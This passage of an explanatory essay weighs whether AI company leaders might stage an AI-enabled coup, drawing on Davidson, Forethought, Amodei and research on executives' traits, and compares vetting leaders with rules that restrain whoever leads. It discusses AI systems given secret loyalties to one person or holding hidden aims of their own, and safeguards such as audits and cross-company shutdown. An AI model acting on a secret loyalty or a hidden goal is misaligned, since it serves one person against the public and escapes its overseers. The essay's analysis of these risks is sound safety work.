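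Most ambitious executives probably want wealth, recognition or the success of a product, and they can get these without breaking the law. A coup would be a poor way to win admiration, because many people would hate and fear the new ruler. Davidson thinks AI company leaders are likely to want more power "on the margin". In the AXRP interview, he gives the example of Elon Musk, who he says changed the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote political views Musk likes. But he thinks an act as extreme as creating a secret loyalty may be "a step too far" for a company leader.

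Competition may also favour cooperative people. A frontier AI developer depends on researchers who could easily move to a rival, investors who can refuse more funding, and governments that can obstruct it. Someone who openly exploited all of them would probably fail long before the company had dangerous AI. The studies of founders give this objection some support. Agreeable founders were slightly more likely to raise money, investors rejected founders who put other people down, and founders came across in their tweets as more trusting and cooperative than employees did.

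AI leaders also have much to lose. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, says that the heads of AI companies seem to have "relatively cushy lives". He adds that a leader who made an AI system secretly loyal to them should worry that it also has secret aims of its own. If there were a one-in-20 chance of this, the leader might hand the country to the AI by mistake.

Davidson replies that a company would already have judged its AI safe enough to release, and that making it loyal to one person might not add much risk. But he accepts Filan's point that a plotter would also need to get the AI into the armed forces quickly, before competitors supplied theirs, and that fear of the AI having hidden aims would discourage this. That fear would deter a careful leader more than an overconfident one, so overconfidence could be dangerous even in a leader who isn't callous.

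The plan might also fail for technical reasons. Davidson points out that somebody could discover a secret loyalty years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the AI. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems, and controlling one would not necessarily give a plotter control of the rest. A head of state would have an easier task, because a president could openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief.

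Research on executives' traits covers ordinary business conduct, and even accounting fraud is very different from using force against a government. Davidson knows of no coup by a weapons manufacturer. The corporate coups he mentions mostly involved rich American companies in poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a military coup in a "banana republic".

### Opportunity and sincere belief

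Forethought's essay answers the objections about motives and losses by suggesting that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would never work towards a coup, but might take part in one if they found they could do so easily.

Opportunity can make up for weak ambition. Suppose a leader values their present life at 1, a failed coup at 0 and ruling the country at *R*, after accounting for any guilt. If *p* is the chance of success, the attempt looks worthwhile when *pR* is greater than 1. A power-hungry leader with an *R* of 4 would need a chance above 25 percent, and a mildly ambitious one with an *R* of 1.1 would need a chance above 91 percent. Neither would try at a 5 percent chance, but both would if AI raised it to 95 percent.

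No opportunity would tempt someone who values ruling at less than 1, whether because they think a coup is wrong or because they would hate the job. So the objection that executives want other things would be decisive if it were true of every leader able to stage a coup, but it is less reassuring if it is true only of most.

Having a lot to lose also protects the public only while the leader expects to keep it. In two of the essay's invented scenarios, the leader starts by reacting to a threat rather than simply wanting to rule. In one, a chief executive builds an army of drones after the government tries to break up the company. If that threat halved the value of the mildly ambitious leader's present life, the chance of success needed to justify a power grab would fall from 91 to 45 percent. In the other, the head of a government AI project makes the AI loyal to himself because he fears that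 Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon.

Selection for cooperation also offers limited reassurance, because researchers, investors and officials can reject a leader who treats them badly while he or she needs them, but they can't observe how that leader would treat them once AI had made them unnecessary. When Bendahan and colleagues gave Swiss students real power over others' earnings, even leaders who had scored well for honesty became more selfish as their power grew.

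Davidson thinks weapons manufacturers have never staged coups because they don't command the soldiers who use their weapons and because armies buy from several companies. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and one AI company might end up supplying the AI that designs all of them. If Davidson is right, the absence of corporate coups in rich democracies reflects a lack of opportunity more than executives' character.

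Concern for humanity would not necessarily prevent a power grab. *What is malevolence?* argues that dark traits are compatible with sincere moral beliefs. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for the communist cause, and Hitler, by one account, described slaughterhouses to his dinner guests to try to turn them against meat. The post also describes communal narcissists, who see themselves as exceptionally caring and want admiration for it. Such a person might be drawn to a company that promises to save the world from dangerous AI, and then conclude that nobody else can be trusted with the technology. A selfless person could reach the same conclusion by honest reasoning, particularly if they believed a worse rival was about to take control.

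This reply creates a problem for the argument from character. If open selfishness and a sincere mission both count as warning signs, almost every AI leader will show one, and we can't use either to decide whom to worry about. A better sign might be how leaders with a mission react when others disagree with it, for example whether they let a board or regulator overrule them on something they care about.

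Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, which he calls "very made up". He reasons that a coup requires perhaps two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40 percent: someone in charge would have to do something egregious before anyone put effective checks in place, and the plan would have to work. Together these give 16 percent, which he treats as being in the same rough range. Character mostly affects the first step. If the people in charge were half as likely to take it, the total would fall to 8 percent, but personality research is far too imprecise to determine whether the chance of that step is 40 percent, 20 percent or 2 percent.

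### What AI leaders say about the risk

Some AI leaders have feared a power grab by a rival since at least 2017, when OpenAI's founders wrote about avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize or abuse power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one, in a passage quoted that month by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

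Amodei ranks companies below governments because they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". Much of what a company would have to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal, or at least look very suspicious. But he thinks a company could use its products to "brainwash" its users, who may number in the tens or hundreds of millions. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate, because it is designed to protect shareholders and prevent familiar abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use AI for propaganda or let single individuals use large amounts of computing power "in unaccountable ways".

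He explains whom he fears by looking at who has the most access to AI, who already has the most political power and who has a history of repression. He does not mention personality, and a company leader could meet the first condition without having any dark traits.

In an interview reported by Fortune (2026) in February, Amodei said that there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading AI companies and that power had become concentrated "almost by accident". If he is right, selection for dark traits has been weak, and AI leaders should resemble the many other people who could have had their jobs. Sutskever suggested something closer to the opposite when he said in his deposition that whoever controls AGI will probably be good at gaining power. Neither man offered data. Leaders who say their success was partly luck may be modest or accurate, but they may also prefer that explanation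 to one that mentions their ambition.

Amodei's warning is not strong evidence about his own character, since a leader who wanted the public's trust could say the same things. The promises he proposes would be more informative if a company made them binding and let outsiders check its records of who used its computers and for what.

### Vetting leaders or restraining whoever leads

People who fear a power grab can try to keep dangerous individuals out of important jobs, or they can introduce rules that make a power grab difficult for anyone who has the job. The two approaches depend on very different evidence:

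| Response | What would have to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Personality tests | Candidates cannot fake the results, and the trait strongly predicts who would seize power |
| Background checks | Past deceit or abuse predicts later abuse, and investigators can find it |
| "Fit and proper" tests | The same as for background checks, and a regulator can reject a founder |
| Rules for whoever is in charge | Some leaders might be tempted, and others can enforce the rules against them |

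Personality tests are the most demanding option. Althaus and Baumann hope for "manipulation-proof" measures, perhaps using brain scans that show whether someone feels distress at another person's pain. No such measure exists, and one would be hard to develop because researchers would need known cases to calibrate it. Most diagnosed psychopaths were caught or sought help, so their brains may differ from those of the controlled, successful people who worry Althaus and Baumann most. They also warn that governments could use such tests to label opponents psychopaths.

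Even a perfect test for extreme callousness might remove only about a tenth of the danger. In the earlier model, in which callousness correlated at 0.3 with the propensity to seize power, only about one in ten of those who would act were extremely callous.

Background checks rely on conduct, which is harder to fake. Althaus and Baumann compare them to the investigation for a US top-secret clearance, in which officials interview current and former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, review medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a lie detector. Such checks are intrusive, but the stakes at a frontier AI company might justify them. The finding that executives with legal infractions were more likely to commit accounting fraud gives some support for using background checks. They would still miss a person who behaved well while others were watching, or who changed after gaining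 power.

British regulators already assess the character of bank chief executives before approving their appointment. The "fit and proper" test covers honesty, integrity and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. Regulators can reject a candidate for having misled a previous regulator, for example, without having to establish whether the cause was narcissism, greed or panic, or to predict a particular crime. A similar test for leaders of AI companies would need the force of law, because a founder who controls the votes could ignore an adverse finding by the company's own board.

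Vetting only chief executives would also miss other people who could give an AI system a secret loyalty. Davidson thinks the employees best placed to do this would be those who train the system's personality and goals, especially if they worked with the people who test it. A company would have to vet both teams and repeat the checks as staff and circumstances changed.

Forethought's essay recommends rules that apply to everyone, including the most senior executives. Companies would record how staff use powerful AI, require several people to approve risky work and divide the development of each system between separate teams. Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, and AI systems would refuse to help create them. Several groups would have access to the most capable AI, so no leader could keep it to themselves. Davidson also suggests that an army could use AI from two companies,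 so that one company's system controls a robot and the other's can shut it down.

These rules don't require anyone to know which leaders are dangerous. They would be worth having even if AI leaders were no more callous than the public, as long as there were a real chance that someone able to seize power would be tempted to do so. They would also work against a leader whose character had changed in office, and they could stop opportunists by preventing easy opportunities. Trait research could still influence how much a company or government should spend on them, because strong evidence that AI leaders were unusually ruthless would justify stricter and more expensive rules.

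A powerful leader may be able to weaken rules before attempting a power grab, and staff may resent controls that slow their work. Forethought replies that some safeguards cannot be removed without other people's consent, such as a company's contract with a government, which neither side can change alone.

It is also hard to decide which rules an AI system should follow. Filan observes that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and that AI systems that always enforced existing law could prevent changes later generations would welcome. Davidson agrees that this might lock in too much. Laws may also protect less against a president than against a chief executive, because a president could argue that the law entitles them to command a robot army.

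Rules depend on the people who enforce them, so character still matters, but it matters less when power is divided. Suppose a company needs approval from three people to remove the safeguards on its most capable AI, and each has a one-in-ten chance of abusing that authority. The chance that all three would abuse it is one in 1,000 if they are independent, but could be close to one in ten if the chief executive chose them all for their loyalty. Investigators could check how the three were appointed and whether the chief executive can dismiss them, which is much easier than measuring how callous they are.
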